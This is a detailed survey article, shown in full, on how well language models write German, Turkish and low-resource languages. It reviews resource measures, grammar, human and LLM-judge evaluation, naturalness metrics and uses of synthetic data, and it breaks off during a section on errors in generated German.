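# The quality of text that language models write in German, Turkish and low-resource languages, and its use as synthetic data

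## What counts as a low-resource language, and what counts as good text?

A large language model is a program that writes text after being trained on an enormous quantity of text from the web, books and other sources. Companies now offer such models in a hundred or more languages, but the training text is spread far less evenly. In one large public archive, about two in five web pages are in English, and most of the world's languages barely appear. In many languages, models make more grammatical mistakes than in English, follow the user's request less closely, or sound less like a native speaker. These problems affect people who read the output and people who train new models, since older models' output is often used as training material.

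German has a lot of text on the web, and models write it mostly without grammatical mistakes, though their German often reads like a translation from English. Turkish has less text and builds long words out of suffixes, so a model has more ways to make a mistake within a single word.

### How a model writes, and what synthetic data are for

A model reads and writes in tokens, each of them a word or a piece of a word. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it. Its output at every step is a list of probabilities, one for each token in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. For a text of tokens $x_1$ to $x_n$, training reduces the quantity

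$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

averaged over the whole body of text. The formula has no term for grammar, truth or style. If a model puts German verbs in the right place, that is because the right placement made the next token easier to predict. And a language that supplies one percent of the tokens supplies one percent of the terms in the sum. After pretraining, developers continue with much smaller collections of instructions and good answers, and with ratings of which answers people prefer.

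A language model writes by repeating this prediction. Each time, the model computes the probabilities for the next token, a sampling procedure picks one, and the program appends it to the text. Earlier tokens stay fixed, so they limit what can follow. After *ein neues* ("a new") in a German sentence, only a neuter noun is correct, even if a noun of another gender would have suited the meaning better. In Turkish, this also happens within words, because a long word usually takes several tokens. The average number of tokens per word is called the tokenizer's fertility.

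Synthetic data are machine-generated or machine-translated texts used to train or test a model. They are mainly useful for filling gaps. A developer may have billions of words of Turkish web text but hardly any Turkish questions with good answers, or no labelled examples for a particular task. *ufakzeka-1* (2026) describes a small Turkish model with 151 million parameters, whose pretraining mix combines filtered web pages with machine-made stories, web text and mathematics from TÜBİTAK BİLGEM, a Turkish state research centre. A later stage adds collections of questions and answers formatted as ordinary documents.

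Test sets can be synthetic too. For *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca*, Altinok (2025) needed Turkish sentences that break a rule, which textbooks do not supply in bulk. Altinok collected 3,630 sentences from Turkish textbooks and linguistics books and had a language model, Snowflake Arctic, write three faulty variants of each. Human reviewers kept 6,686 of the 10,890 variants, or about 61%. Without the reviewers, the unusable remainder would have gone into the test. The discard rate does not measure how often the model makes mistakes in ordinary Turkish, because the model was instructed to produce violations of a given type. Elsewhere, the paper contradicts this account by describing this part of the test as entirely handmade, with no generation by a model, so a reader relying on that description would mistake synthetic sentences for human ones.

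Synthetic data is usually compared with gold data, which consists of examples that people wrote or labelled. Native text is a narrower category, limited to what people wrote directly in the language, without translating. Altinok used native Turkish sources for nearly all the other tasks, arguing that translated test sets contain poor translations and foreign cultural assumptions and don't account for how Turkish forms words.

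### How much text a language has

A low-resource language is one with little digital text available for training. Researchers differ on how little text a language must have to count as low-resource.

The most common measure of a language's resources is its share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. A program called Compact Language Detector 2 identifies up to three languages for each HTML page, and the published percentages count only the first (Common Crawl, 2024). The percentages therefore reflect the number of pages, but not their length, their quality or how many remain after a developer filters them. Common Crawl also acknowledges that "our data has always been biased towards English content". Leading developers rarely publish what their models trained on, so the share serves as a proxy for the amount of training data in a language, which outsiders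 cannot measure.

*M-GATE*, a benchmark of grammar and translation in 30 languages (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), reports that English made up 41.06% of the March 2026 crawl and German 5.98%. Turkish is not among the 30 languages, but *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026) reports that Turkish made up 1.35% of the July 2026 crawl.

| Language | March 2026 crawl | July 2026 crawl |
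|---|---|---|
| English | 41.06% | 40.58% |
| German | 5.98% | – |
| Turkish | – | 1.35% |
| Persian | – | 0.70% |
| Arabic | 0.65% | 0.65% |
| Icelandic | 0.038% | – |
| Assamese | 0.004% | – |
| Fijian | 0.0001% | – |

English and Arabic appear in both columns and hardly changed between the two crawls, so it is reasonable to compare the columns roughly. English has about seven times as many pages as German and thirty times as many as Turkish. German has four to five times as many as Turkish, and Turkish has roughly ten thousand times as many as Fijian. Burkert and colleagues warn that the detector probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, which affects Assamese but none of the main comparisons here.

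Counts of text after filtering support the same conclusion. *FineWeb2* (2025), a large multilingual collection for pretraining, holds about 262 billion words of German in 496 million documents and 42 billion words of Turkish in 95 million. German has about six times as many words and five times as many documents and bytes, but the amount of Turkish is still large. The word count slightly overstates the gap, because one Turkish word often translates to several German ones.

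The other common measure is a scale from 0 to 5. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) sorted the world's languages by the labelled examples and raw text available for language technology, with class 5 having the most. English and German are in class 5, and *OpenBibleTTS* (2026) lists Turkish in class 4. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (Valentini, Wright and colleagues, 2026) notes that Greek is in class 3, which still puts it ahead of nearly 95% of languages, while Pashto, with about 50 million speakers, is in class 1.

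Papers turn these numbers into labels such as "high" and "medium", but they draw the lines in different places. *MLAIRE* (2026) counts classes 4 and 5 together as high-resource, so German and Turkish are in the same group. *Lost in Translation* (2023) puts English alone in its top category and German one step down, among six high-resource languages. *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) lists Turkish at 0.99% of Common Crawl and calls it medium-resource. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) counts anything above 1% as high and anything below 0.1% as low, so the July figure would make Turkish high-resource. Vietnamese, also at 0.99% in the 2024 table, has crossed the 1% line in the same way, and neither language needs to have changed much for this to happen.

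German is high-resource on all of these schemes. Turkish falls between high- and low-resource, and none of the schemes that classify it put it in the low band. It has less data than English, but so does every other language in the table, including German. Results from Assamese or Fijian therefore do not carry over to Turkish without further argument.

A single scale also doesn't show what kind of material is missing. Mortazavi and colleagues make this point about Persian, which they call "annotation-scarce" because it has a corpus of 72.9 billion tokens but lacks labelled data in several specialist fields. Turkish speech data is similarly uneven. *FreyaTTS* (2026), a paper on speech synthesis, describes Turkish as neither high- nor low-resource and finds only tens of hours of it in two standard public collections of read speech. The number of speakers is a poor guide to how much material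 a language has. In the 2024 table, Hindi has 610 million speakers and 0.18% of Common Crawl, while Polish has 41 million speakers and 1.76%.

### Some Turkish and German grammar

Turkish is agglutinative, meaning that it forms words by adding suffixes in sequence, each with its own meaning. For example, *evlerimizden* ("from our houses") consists of *ev* (house), *-ler* (plural), *-imiz* (our) and *-den* (from). A noun can be singular or plural, have any of six possessors or none, and take any of six cases. That gives *ev* 2 × 7 × 6 = 84 combinations before any further suffixes, though a few are spelled the same, compared with four common forms for the German noun *Haus*.

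The vowels of most Turkish suffixes change to suit the word they join, a rule called vowel harmony. The plural suffix is *-ler* when the word's last vowel is e, i, ö or ü, and *-lar* when it is a, ı, o or u, as in *evler* ("houses") and *atlar* ("horses").

Turkish verb endings mark grammatical person, so speakers usually drop the pronoun. *Geldim* means "I came", and adding *ben* ("I") emphasizes who came. The third-person pronoun *o* can mean "he", "she" or "it", so a translator working into English often has to find the person's gender elsewhere in the text.

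Turkish past-tense endings are also evidential, meaning that they mark how the speaker knows something. *Geldi* means that someone came and the speaker saw it or vouches for it. *Gelmiş* means that the speaker has heard or inferred that someone came. English speakers can add this information with words such as "apparently", but they don't have to. *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (2026) tests whether people and ten language models fill a blank with the ending that suits the source of the information.

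German words are short by comparison, and the difficulty is mostly in making them agree. Every noun is masculine, feminine or neuter, and articles and adjectives change with the noun's gender, number and case, which marks its role in the sentence. *Der Hund beißt den Mann* means "the dog bites the man". Swapping the articles gives *Den Hund beißt der Mann*, "the man bites the dog", although the nouns and verb stay in the same order.

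German verbs also have fixed positions. In a main clause that makes a statement, the conjugated verb comes second, so *Sie kommt heute* ("she is coming today") becomes *Heute kommt sie* when "today" comes first. In most subordinate clauses, the conjugated verb goes at the end, as in *weil sie heute kommt* ("because she is coming today"). A participle also goes at the end of a main clause, sometimes many words after its auxiliary verb.

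### Three kinds of quality

A text is grammatical if it follows the rules of the language's written standard. Linguists put an asterisk before a form that breaks them. For example, \**evlar* for *evler* breaks Turkish vowel harmony. Any Turkish reader will notice the error but will still understand at once that the word means "houses". This definition works only if a standard exists. Burkert and colleagues left Kurdish out of their benchmark because it has two competing standards, two writing systems and no single authority to settle disputes.

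A text is semantically faithful if it conveys what the prompt, source or data required, with nothing altered or lost. Suppose a model is given a source in which a visitor has apparently arrived, and it writes *geldi* instead of *gelmiş*. The sentence is correct Turkish and sounds ordinary, but it presents hearsay as something the writer vouches for. Readers can catch this error only by comparing the output with the source, however good their Turkish. Similarly, the two German sentences about the dog and the man are both grammatical, but at most one of them matches the source.

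A text is natural if it reads as though a native speaker wrote it. German traditionally gives a year either bare, *2024*, or as *im Jahr 2024*, so a model that writes *in 2024* has copied the English preposition. German readers still understand the phrase, and the preposition doesn't change the meaning. It is debatable whether this is a grammatical error, because the form is common in business German but careful writers still avoid it. Such cases are on the border between grammar and style, and Burkert and colleagues told their linguists to keep contested usages out of the grammar test. A clearer example is a Turkish paragraph that repeats *ben* ("I") before every verb, which breaks no rule and misstates nothing but reads like English written with Turkish words.

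One mistake can of course do damage on two counts. \**Heute sie kommt* follows English word order and is ungrammatical as well as unnatural.

Much of the unnatural text at issue is translationese, meaning that it has the statistical and stylistic traces that set translated text apart from text first written in the language. Valentini and colleagues distinguish two sources of these traces. Some come from translation itself, whatever the languages involved, because translators tend to simplify and to spell out what the original left implicit. Others, called interference, come from a particular source language, as when German text copies *in 2024* from English.

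Human translators leave such traces too. For German speeches in the European Parliament, Valentini and colleagues trained a classifier that distinguishes native text from human translations from English almost without error, using surface features such as function words and part-of-speech sequences. A single phrase such as *in 2024* is weak evidence of translation, since many Germans write it themselves, so the frequencies of such features have to be measured over a long stretch of text.

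Text can also be unnatural without being translationese. A model may overuse certain phrases or sentence lengths in any language. Valentini and colleagues included English in their comparison because a pattern that is just as strong in a model's English is hard to attribute to translation from English.

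## How is text quality measured and compared across languages?

Researchers use different measures for grammaticality, faithfulness and naturalness. The usual standard is the judgement of native speakers, and automatic scores are hard to interpret until researchers have compared them with their judgements.

### Ratings by native speakers

In a blind rating, the raters don't know who or what wrote a text. Several people score it, usually from 1 to 5, and the researchers average the scores or take the most common one.

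Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025), in *MENLO*, ran a large human evaluation in 47 language varieties, including German, Turkish and several varieties of English. They recruited native speakers of each variety from the regions where it is spoken. The raters saw two answers to the same prompt in random order and scored each for fluency, general tone, local tone or local facts. The answers came from models such as GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. At least three people rated each pair.

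Every point on the scale had a written description to help raters score consistently. For local facts, a 1 meant obvious errors or invented information, a 3 meant no obvious errors but some claims that could mislead, and a 5 required detail that would interest even a local. In a pilot, the researchers rated answers in five languages they spoke and struggled to agree, so they revised the prompts, the guidelines and the rating tool. On questions about local tone, the share of German ratings within one point of each other then rose from 74% to 92%, but the Italian share fell from 79% to 71%.

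Raw agreement can look better than it is. In *SEAHORSE* (2023), a collection of 96,645 rated summaries in six languages, trained raters answered yes-or-no questions. They judged grammar from the summary alone, and only then saw the source article and judged whether it supported everything in the summary. This order keeps grammaticality apart from faithfulness. On grammar, pairs of raters agreed 89% of the time. But most summaries were grammatical, and two people who say yes to nearly everything will agree often without reading carefully. Statistics such as Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha correct for this. In the simplest form,

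$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If two raters each accept 90% of texts at random, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. An observed agreement of 89% then gives (0.89 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.39, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The actual alpha for grammar in *SEAHORSE* was 0.35, so the raters often disagreed about which summaries contained mistakes.

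For fluency, Whitehouse and colleagues report inter-rater agreement (alpha) of 0.76 in German, 0.79 in British English and 0.85 in Turkish. High agreement means that the raters of one language share a standard, but Turkish raters may still be stricter or more lenient than German ones.

Studies with human raters are expensive, and smaller languages often get fewer raters. In *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (2026), two people per language rated fluency, and each text's score was the average of their two ratings. If one rater is a point stricter than most speakers, the language's score drops by half a point.

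### How the rating method affects the ranking

*Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, by Popp, Keck and colleagues, compares six ways of collecting human judgements. The study took place at Fraunhofer IIS, a German research institute, but the texts were in English, and raters only had to reach an upper-intermediate level on a short English test. It therefore provides evidence about rating methods but not about the quality of German text.

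Four of the six methods produce a ranking. Raters can score each text from 1 to 5, say whether it meets a criterion, choose the better of two texts, or pick the best and worst of four. The other two methods collect spoken and written comments. Popp and colleagues gave each ranking method to five people, who judged the same eight texts: a good and a bad answer from each of four models.

| Method | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
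|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 | Luminous | Mistral |
| Meets the criterion or not | GPT-4 | Llama 2 | Luminous | Mistral |
| Better of two | GPT-4 | Luminous | Llama 2 | Mistral |
| Best and worst of four | GPT-4 | Mistral | Llama 2 | Luminous |

The last row follows the scores in the paper's appendix. The main text puts Mistral last under this method too, which those scores contradict.

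GPT-4 ranked first under all four methods, but it never wrote the highest-rated text. Luminous wrote it under three methods and Llama 2 under the fourth. GPT-4 ranked first because even its worst answer was good, whereas the worst answer from Luminous was a list of bare letters. Someone who generates several answers and keeps the best one might reasonably prefer a different model.

Five raters per method are too few to rank models reliably, as Popp and colleagues acknowledge, so some of the changes between rows may be noise. They estimate that a properly sized comparison of the four models would cost about €170 with scores from 1 to 5 and about €3,700 with pairwise choices. Raters also had trouble telling "fluency" from "readability", even with definitions in front of them, a problem that only the interviews revealed.

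### Why 4.3 in Turkish and 4.7 in English are not directly comparable

Suppose a model's answers average 4.3 in Turkish and 4.7 in English on the same scale, with different people rating each language. The Turkish raters may simply be stricter, so the gap is not enough to conclude that the model writes better English.

Norms also differ between languages. A German rater who objects to *in 2024* may deduct a point for it, while an English rater has no reason to. The prompts also differ slightly, because Whitehouse and colleagues wrote templates in English and had native speakers translate and adapt them. One is about how to request a second helping politely at a friend's family gathering, which may call for more elaborate language in one country than in another.

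*SEAHORSE* comes close to a fair comparison across languages, because its raters answered the same questions about the same systems in English, German and Turkish. But the systems were not summarizing the same material, since the German news articles came from online newspapers and the Turkish ones from the BBC.

One remedy is to mix native human text into the rating, without telling the raters, and to subtract its score from the model's. The numbers in this example are invented:

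| Language | Model's text | Native human text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.7 | 4.9 | −0.2 |
| German | 4.5 | 4.8 | −0.3 |
| Turkish | 4.3 | 4.4 | −0.1 |

The model's raw scores are highest in English and lowest in Turkish, but its scores are closest to those of human text in Turkish and furthest from them in German. The Turkish raters in this example gave lower scores to both human and model text.

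Raters also mark down human-written text. In *SEAHORSE*, they accepted the grammar of 91% of the human-written summaries and 90% of those from a fine-tuned version of Google's PaLM model. Judged by its score alone, the model would seem to have a grammar problem in one summary out of ten, but the human-written summaries scored only one percentage point higher.

Subtraction has its own weaknesses. The human text has to be of the same kind, since a comparison with professional journalism is harder than one with forum posts. The method also assumes that a step from 4.3 to 4.4 means as much as a step from 4.8 to 4.9, which is doubtful near the top of the scale. And it adds noise. With 100 texts behind each average and a standard deviation of one point, each average has a standard error of 0.1. Comparing the Turkish difference with the English one involves four averages, so the standard error doubles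 to 0.2, which is twice the effect in the table. Bringing it down to 0.05 would take 1,600 texts in each cell. (The fluency ratings of Whitehouse and colleagues had a standard deviation of 1.11, so the assumption of one point is realistic.)

### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair consists of two sentences that differ in a single point, which makes one correct and the other wrong:

- *Ich weiß, dass sie heute kommt.* ("I know that she is coming today.")
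- \**Ich weiß, dass sie kommt heute.*

A program runs both sentences in a pair through the model and adds up the logarithms of each sentence's token probabilities, as in pretraining, rather than asking the model which sentence is right. The model passes if the correct sentence has the higher total. Its score is the share of pairs it passes, and guessing gives 50%.

Suppose that after *dass sie* the model gives *kommt* a probability of 0.08 and *heute* a probability of 0.05. The wrong sentence has the higher probability so far, because *dass sie kommt* could be the start of a correct one. But *kommt* has a probability of 0.2 after *dass sie heute*, while *heute* has a probability of 0.001 after *dass sie kommt*. Multiplying the two probabilities for each sentence gives 0.01 for the correct order and 0.00008 for the wrong one, so the model passes.

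Minimal pairs test whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. The method takes little compute and shows which rule a model has trouble with. TurBLiMP is a collection of such pairs for Turkish. Test writers try to keep the two sentences the same length, since each extra token lowers a sentence's total probability.

A high score still doesn't show how often a model makes mistakes when it writes. Sampling sometimes picks an unlikely token, and a long text has many chances for this to happen. A model can also avoid constructions it handles badly, so those errors never appear in its text. Minimal pairs of this kind also test only grammar, so a Turkish paragraph that repeats *ben* ("I") before every verb would pass.

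### Perplexity and other quick measures

Some researchers use the same probabilities to estimate naturalness. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, on average per token:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

*The Art of Asking* (2025) and *Polyglot Teachers* (2026), two studies of synthetic data, both treat low perplexity as a sign of natural text. This can work within one language, but comparisons between languages are unreliable because perplexity is averaged over tokens and so depends on how the tokenizer splits words. If a model gives a word a total probability of 1 in 1,000, the word's perplexity is 1,000 when it is a single token but only 10, the cube root, when it is split into three. Text in a language with longer words can therefore have much lower perplexity without being more natural. Clichés also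 tend to have low perplexity, as does translationese when the model was trained on many translations.

*Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* adds a cruder check, the share of a text's words missing from a dictionary of the language. This catches a model that slips into another language. For Turkish, the dictionary would have to include suffixed forms such as *evlerimizden*, or the check would count correct words as foreign.

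*MUG-Eval* (2025) uses models' success rate on tasks that require communicating in a given language as a proxy for writing quality, without scoring the text itself. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 72% of twenty-questions games in English and 59% in German. When the task was to rebuild computer code from a description, the success rate was higher in German (88%) than in English (85%). These scores also depend on reading and reasoning, and a text can be clear enough for the task even if it sounds nothing like a native speaker's.

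### Naturalness over a whole collection of texts

In *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024) ask whether a group of native speakers could have produced a model's texts, taken as a whole. One passive sentence in a Chinese text is unremarkable, but a thousand in a collection where native writers would use two hundred are a sign of English influence. The researchers introduce two measures that compare the words and sentence structures of generated and human texts directly. These draw on earlier measures such as MAUVE (2021), which also compared the distributions of generated and human text but relied on another language model to represent the texts. As far as they know, theirs is the first systematic study of naturalness in multilingual models' writing outside machine translation.

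The lexical measure compares how often each word occurs in human text, $P$, and in the model's text, $Q$. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(P \| Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(P \| M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(Q \| M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

Here $M$ is the average of the two distributions, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(P \| M)$ is the sum of $P(w) \log \frac{P(w)}{M(w)}$ over all words $w$. Identical distributions score 0. Suppose a language has only two words, and people use the first 80% of the time while the model uses it 50% of the time. The average distribution is then 65% to 35%. With logarithms to base 2, the two Kullback–Leibler divergences are 0.078 and 0.068, so the score is their average, 0.073, or 7.3 as a percentage.

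The syntactic measure compares sentence structures. A parser turns each sentence into a tree that links every word to the word it depends on, and labels the words as nouns, verbs and so on. In *Sie kommt heute*, the pronoun and the adverb both hang from the verb. A procedure called the Weisfeiler–Lehman kernel then counts matching labels in two trees:

$$K(T_1, T_2) = \sum_{h=0}^{H} \sum_{v_1 \in V_1} \sum_{v_2 \in V_2} \delta(\ell_h(v_1), \ell_h(v_2))$$

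where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the words of the two trees, $\ell_h(v)$ is the label of word $v$ in round $h$, and $\delta$ is 1 if two labels match and 0 otherwise. In round 0, any verb matches any other verb. In round 1, each label also includes the labels of the neighbouring words in the tree, so a verb with a pronoun and an adverb matches only verbs with the same neighbours. Guo and colleagues stop after round 2, which takes in the neighbours' neighbours. They scale the result to between 0 and 1 and combine it over all pairs of sentences, using a quantity called the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

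$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{N_h^2} \sum_{i,i'} K_{ii'} + \frac{1}{N_m^2} \sum_{j,j'} K_{jj'} - \frac{2}{N_h N_m} \sum_{i,j} K_{ij}$$

The first term is the average similarity among the $N_h$ human sentences, and the second is the average among the $N_m$ model sentences. The last term subtracts twice the average similarity between the two groups. If the groups use the same structures equally often, the result is close to 0.

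The kernel records a word's neighbours but not their order. If the parser links the words correctly, *Heute kommt sie* and the ungrammatical \**Heute sie kommt* give the same tree, so the measure misses a mistake that German readers notice. It also misses wrong suffixes, because the labels record only the part of speech. The measure can show that a model overuses a structure, but not whether its sentences are grammatical.

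#### Results in English, French and Chinese

For a fair comparison, Guo and colleagues collected 3,722 popular topics with Wikipedia entries in English, French and Chinese, and asked six open models to describe each topic in each language. They also compared samples of human text with each other, which supplies the kind of baseline that ratings often lack. The human lexical divergence was 23.1 in English, 24.3 in French and 25.9 in Chinese. Subtracting these values from three of the models' scores gives:

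| Lexical divergence above the human value | English | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-v0.3 (7B) | 0.2 | 4.5 | 13.1 |
| Qwen2 (7B) | 2.2 | 6.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 3.7 | 7.3 | 7.4 |

All three are closest to human word choice in English and furthest from it in Chinese, although Llama's French and Chinese are nearly level.

Guo and colleagues warn against comparing the syntactic scores across languages, because the grammar scheme analyses some languages in finer detail than others. Within each of the three languages, the gap between human and model text is large, with human text scoring about 3 and the models between 10 and 24. Even in English, the best model scored 13.6, so influence from English cannot fully explain the gap.

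Word patterns give more direct evidence of an English accent. Guo and colleagues counted sequences of a pronoun, an auxiliary and a verb, such as "he was named", which are often passives. In samples of 40,000 sequences, they found this pattern 175 times in native English, 10 times in native Chinese and 56 times in Chinese written by Llama 3.1.

The newer Llama and Qwen models produced more natural text than their predecessors in all three languages, but the newer Mistral model improved only in Chinese. All six models are small by current standards and date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are more dated than the measures.

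Nobody has shown that readers notice these differences. Guo and colleagues tried to collect human ratings for comparison, but the annotators found it hard to judge naturalness from single texts. That difficulty is a fair reason to measure whole collections, but it also leaves unclear what a drop of two points means for a reader.

Turkish would need a further adjustment. Each form of *ev* counts as a separate word, so many words in a sample occur only once, and even two samples of human Turkish would look quite different. For such languages, Guo and colleagues suggest counting meaningful parts of words, such as *-ler* and *-imiz*, which requires a program that splits words reliably. Both measures also need plenty of native text, so they can't be used for many low-resource languages.

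#### Training a model to write more natural Chinese

Guo and colleagues also used the idea to improve a model. They took Chinese prompts with human-written answers and made a worse version of each answer by having a model translate it into English and back. The meaning stays roughly the same, but the text picks up traces of translation. They dropped pairs in which the two versions were nearly identical or differed too much. This left about 10,000 training pairs for essays and 4,300 for questions and answers.

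The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. Here, the synthetic text is the rejected answer.

On questions and answers, the syntactic divergence of Llama 3.1 fell from 12.2 to 9.4, while its lexical divergence barely changed, from 28.05 to 28.01. On essays, the gains were smaller, and in one of the two versions Llama's word choice moved slightly further from human text. The method shifts sentence structure more reliably than vocabulary, at least by the measures that inspired it. Scores on a Chinese knowledge test did not drop.

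The researchers tested only Chinese because they found hardly any collections of native answers in other languages. For French, one large multilingual collection had just 958 usable examples.

In later work, Valentini and colleagues compared generated text with several kinds of reference text to find out how much of the generated text's oddness is translationese. Whitehouse and colleagues returned to using native raters and also assessed tone and local knowledge.

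### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a language model that scores texts in place of human raters. A developer gives it the text, a description of the rating scale and sometimes a second text for comparison. It costs little and accepts almost any language, which makes it attractive where raters are scarce.

*Evaluating the Quality of Benchmark Datasets for Low-Resource Languages* (Umutlu, Cengiz and colleagues, 2025) compared language-model judges with people on 17 widely used Turkish datasets. These are test materials, not samples of a model's writing, and many are translations from English. The researchers drew 100 examples from each dataset, and three people checked every example against six criteria: correct answers, grammar, coherence, fluency, technical terms and fit with Turkish culture. A dataset met the standard if at least 90% of its examples passed on every criterion.

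Twelve of the 17 datasets, or about 70%, failed. The paper also reports that 85% of the criteria were not satisfied. This means that only one of the six criteria, technical terms, reached 90% in most of the datasets, not that 85% of the individual checks failed. Translation did not always explain poor results. MMLU-Pro-TR, a machine-translated test of academic knowledge, passed every criterion, while a collection of real Turkish tweets did very badly on grammar. The choice of human baseline therefore matters, because native text isn't always grammatical.

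GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 2 27B then did the same job. Their majority verdict matched the human one less than 80% of the time on average for every criterion except technical terms, and agreement was lowest for fluency and cultural fit. On the cultural fit of MMLU-Pro-TR, the verdicts matched only 16% of the time. Umutlu and colleagues used yes-or-no labels, so random guessing would have matched about half the time. The match was lower because the models consistently rejected material that Turkish readers found acceptable.

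Language models that judge text agree with human scores more often when they see two answers together than when they score each one separately. Whitehouse and colleagues tested whether a judge's scores ranked two answers in the same order as human scores, with ties as a third possible outcome. GPT-4.1 matched the human result 42% of the time when it scored the answers separately and 59% when it saw both together. Written descriptions of each point on the scale also helped, mostly when the judge saw one answer at a time.

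Both studies used judges from 2024 and 2025. Stronger models now exist, but more recent evidence is still discouraging for some kinds of text. In *The Invisible Gap* (2026), native speakers rated 72 answers in Hindi, Telugu and Kannada written in Latin letters. An LLM's scores differed from theirs by about 4 points out of 12 on average. One answer received 10.4 from the LLM and 3 from the native speaker.

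#### Agreement within a language is not enough

Researchers usually validate a judge by correlating its scores with human ones. In *SRS-Stories* (2025), a study of stories for language learners, the correlation was moderate in English and lower in Chinese and Polish.

Even a perfect correlation with human ratings would not make scores comparable across languages. Suppose a judge gives every Turkish text one point more than Turkish readers do, but gives English texts the same scores as English readers. The correlation is perfect in both languages, yet every comparison between them is off by a point. Jangra (2026), in *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them*, argues against relying on correlation and tests how well a metric predicts human ratings after calibration. Across ten languages, simple measures of text similarity could match strong LLM judges once calibrated. But calibration requires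 human ratings, which many low-resource languages lack.

#### When the judge is weak in the language

Suppose a developer uses one model to judge how well another writes Assamese. If the judge was trained on little Assamese, it will miss many of the mistakes. If both models were trained on the same translated web pages, the judge will also accept the writer's translationese as normal. A high score then reflects the similarity between the two models rather than the quality of the Assamese. Model judges are likely to be least reliable in the languages where human raters are hardest to find.

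*MTQ-Eval* (Pokharel and Agrawal, 2025) shows that models can be much worse at judging text quality in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Pokharel and Agrawal took passages in 115 languages and made damaged copies by swapping three to six words at random. They then trained two models of about 8 billion parameters to label the originals good and the damaged copies bad, and tested them on new passages. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the model based on Aya Expanse scored 0.50 in high-resource languages and 0.07 in low-resource ones. The model based on Llama 3.1 scored 0.38 and 0.16.

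The Aya judge's F1 score, another measure of accuracy, was 0.95 in German but 0.33 in Zulu and several other languages. A judge that gave every passage the same verdict would also score 0.33, if the score is an average over good and bad passages. Training did not fix this, because a model still has to know a language to recognize scrambled text in it.

Scrambled words are much easier to spot than the faults of a modern model. Pokharel and Agrawal note that scrambling may be less noticeable in agglutinative languages, where suffixes show a word's role and word order is freer. They used human translations as the good passages, so training taught the judge to rate translated text as good. A judge could do well on this test and still fail to detect translationese.

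A judge's low scores for a language can reflect worse answers rather than bias. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026), a judge rated answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew below those in English. To check the judge, the researchers translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers originally written in English still scored higher, even though the judge now read them in Hindi. This suggests that the content of the original Hindi answers was worse. The check provides little evidence about naturalness, because it used only machine-translated texts.

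The circularity becomes more serious when a judge's scores are used for training. Whitehouse and colleagues trained a small judge on their human ratings, then trained the model Qwen3-4B to write answers that this judge scored highly. In ten relatively high-resource languages, including German, a different judge, also trained on the human ratings, scored the new answers 0.86 points higher than the old ones on the five-point scale, while native speakers scored them 0.36 points higher. Native speakers preferred the new answers 56% of the time and the old ones 35%, so the answers did improve, but by less than half as much as the judge's scores implied. Whitehouse and colleagues suspect that judges favour a "stylistic caricature" of native writing.

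## How does generated German differ from German written by native speakers?

Language models make few grammatical mistakes in standard German. When German speakers review a model's text line by line, most of the problems they mark concern content. Over longer stretches of text, models also use common words at different rates from native writers, and a classifier trained to recognize translations often labels model-written text as translated.

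### Grammatical mistakes

*GRUFF* (2026) tests whether models choose a pronoun that agrees with a noun, such as *er* ("he") after a masculine one. The models were nearly perfect with masculine and feminine pronouns, even without an earlier sentence showing which pronoun to use. They never produced *xier* or *en*, two recent gender-neutral pronouns, unless the test first supplied them. Like minimal pairs, this test shows that the models have learned a rule, but it doesn't measure how often they break it in a long text.

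*How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (Rios, Fischer and Ebling, 2026) studied the narration that tells blind viewers what is happening on screen. Human professionals, a system built on GPT-4o and another built on open Qwen models described the same film clips in German. A professional audio describer, who did not know where each text came from, labelled the errors and gave each description one to five stars.

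| Writer | All errors per 100 descriptions | Grammar or fluency errors per 100 | Average stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13 | 4 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o | 108 | 12 | 2.4 |
| Qwen | 150 | 19 | 2.0 |

These rates follow from the paper's error and star counts. (Its own average for people, 4.1 stars, seems to include 32 texts that were not audio descriptions and that the researchers meant to leave out.)

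GPT-4o made grammar or fluency errors almost three times as often as people did, but these were only 11% of its errors. The category also includes typos and awkward phrasing, so the number of strictly grammatical errors is lower. The most common error was describing the wrong action, such as saying a man walks when he runs in the film. Many of these errors probably come from misinterpreting the film, so they are weak evidence of how well the model writes German.

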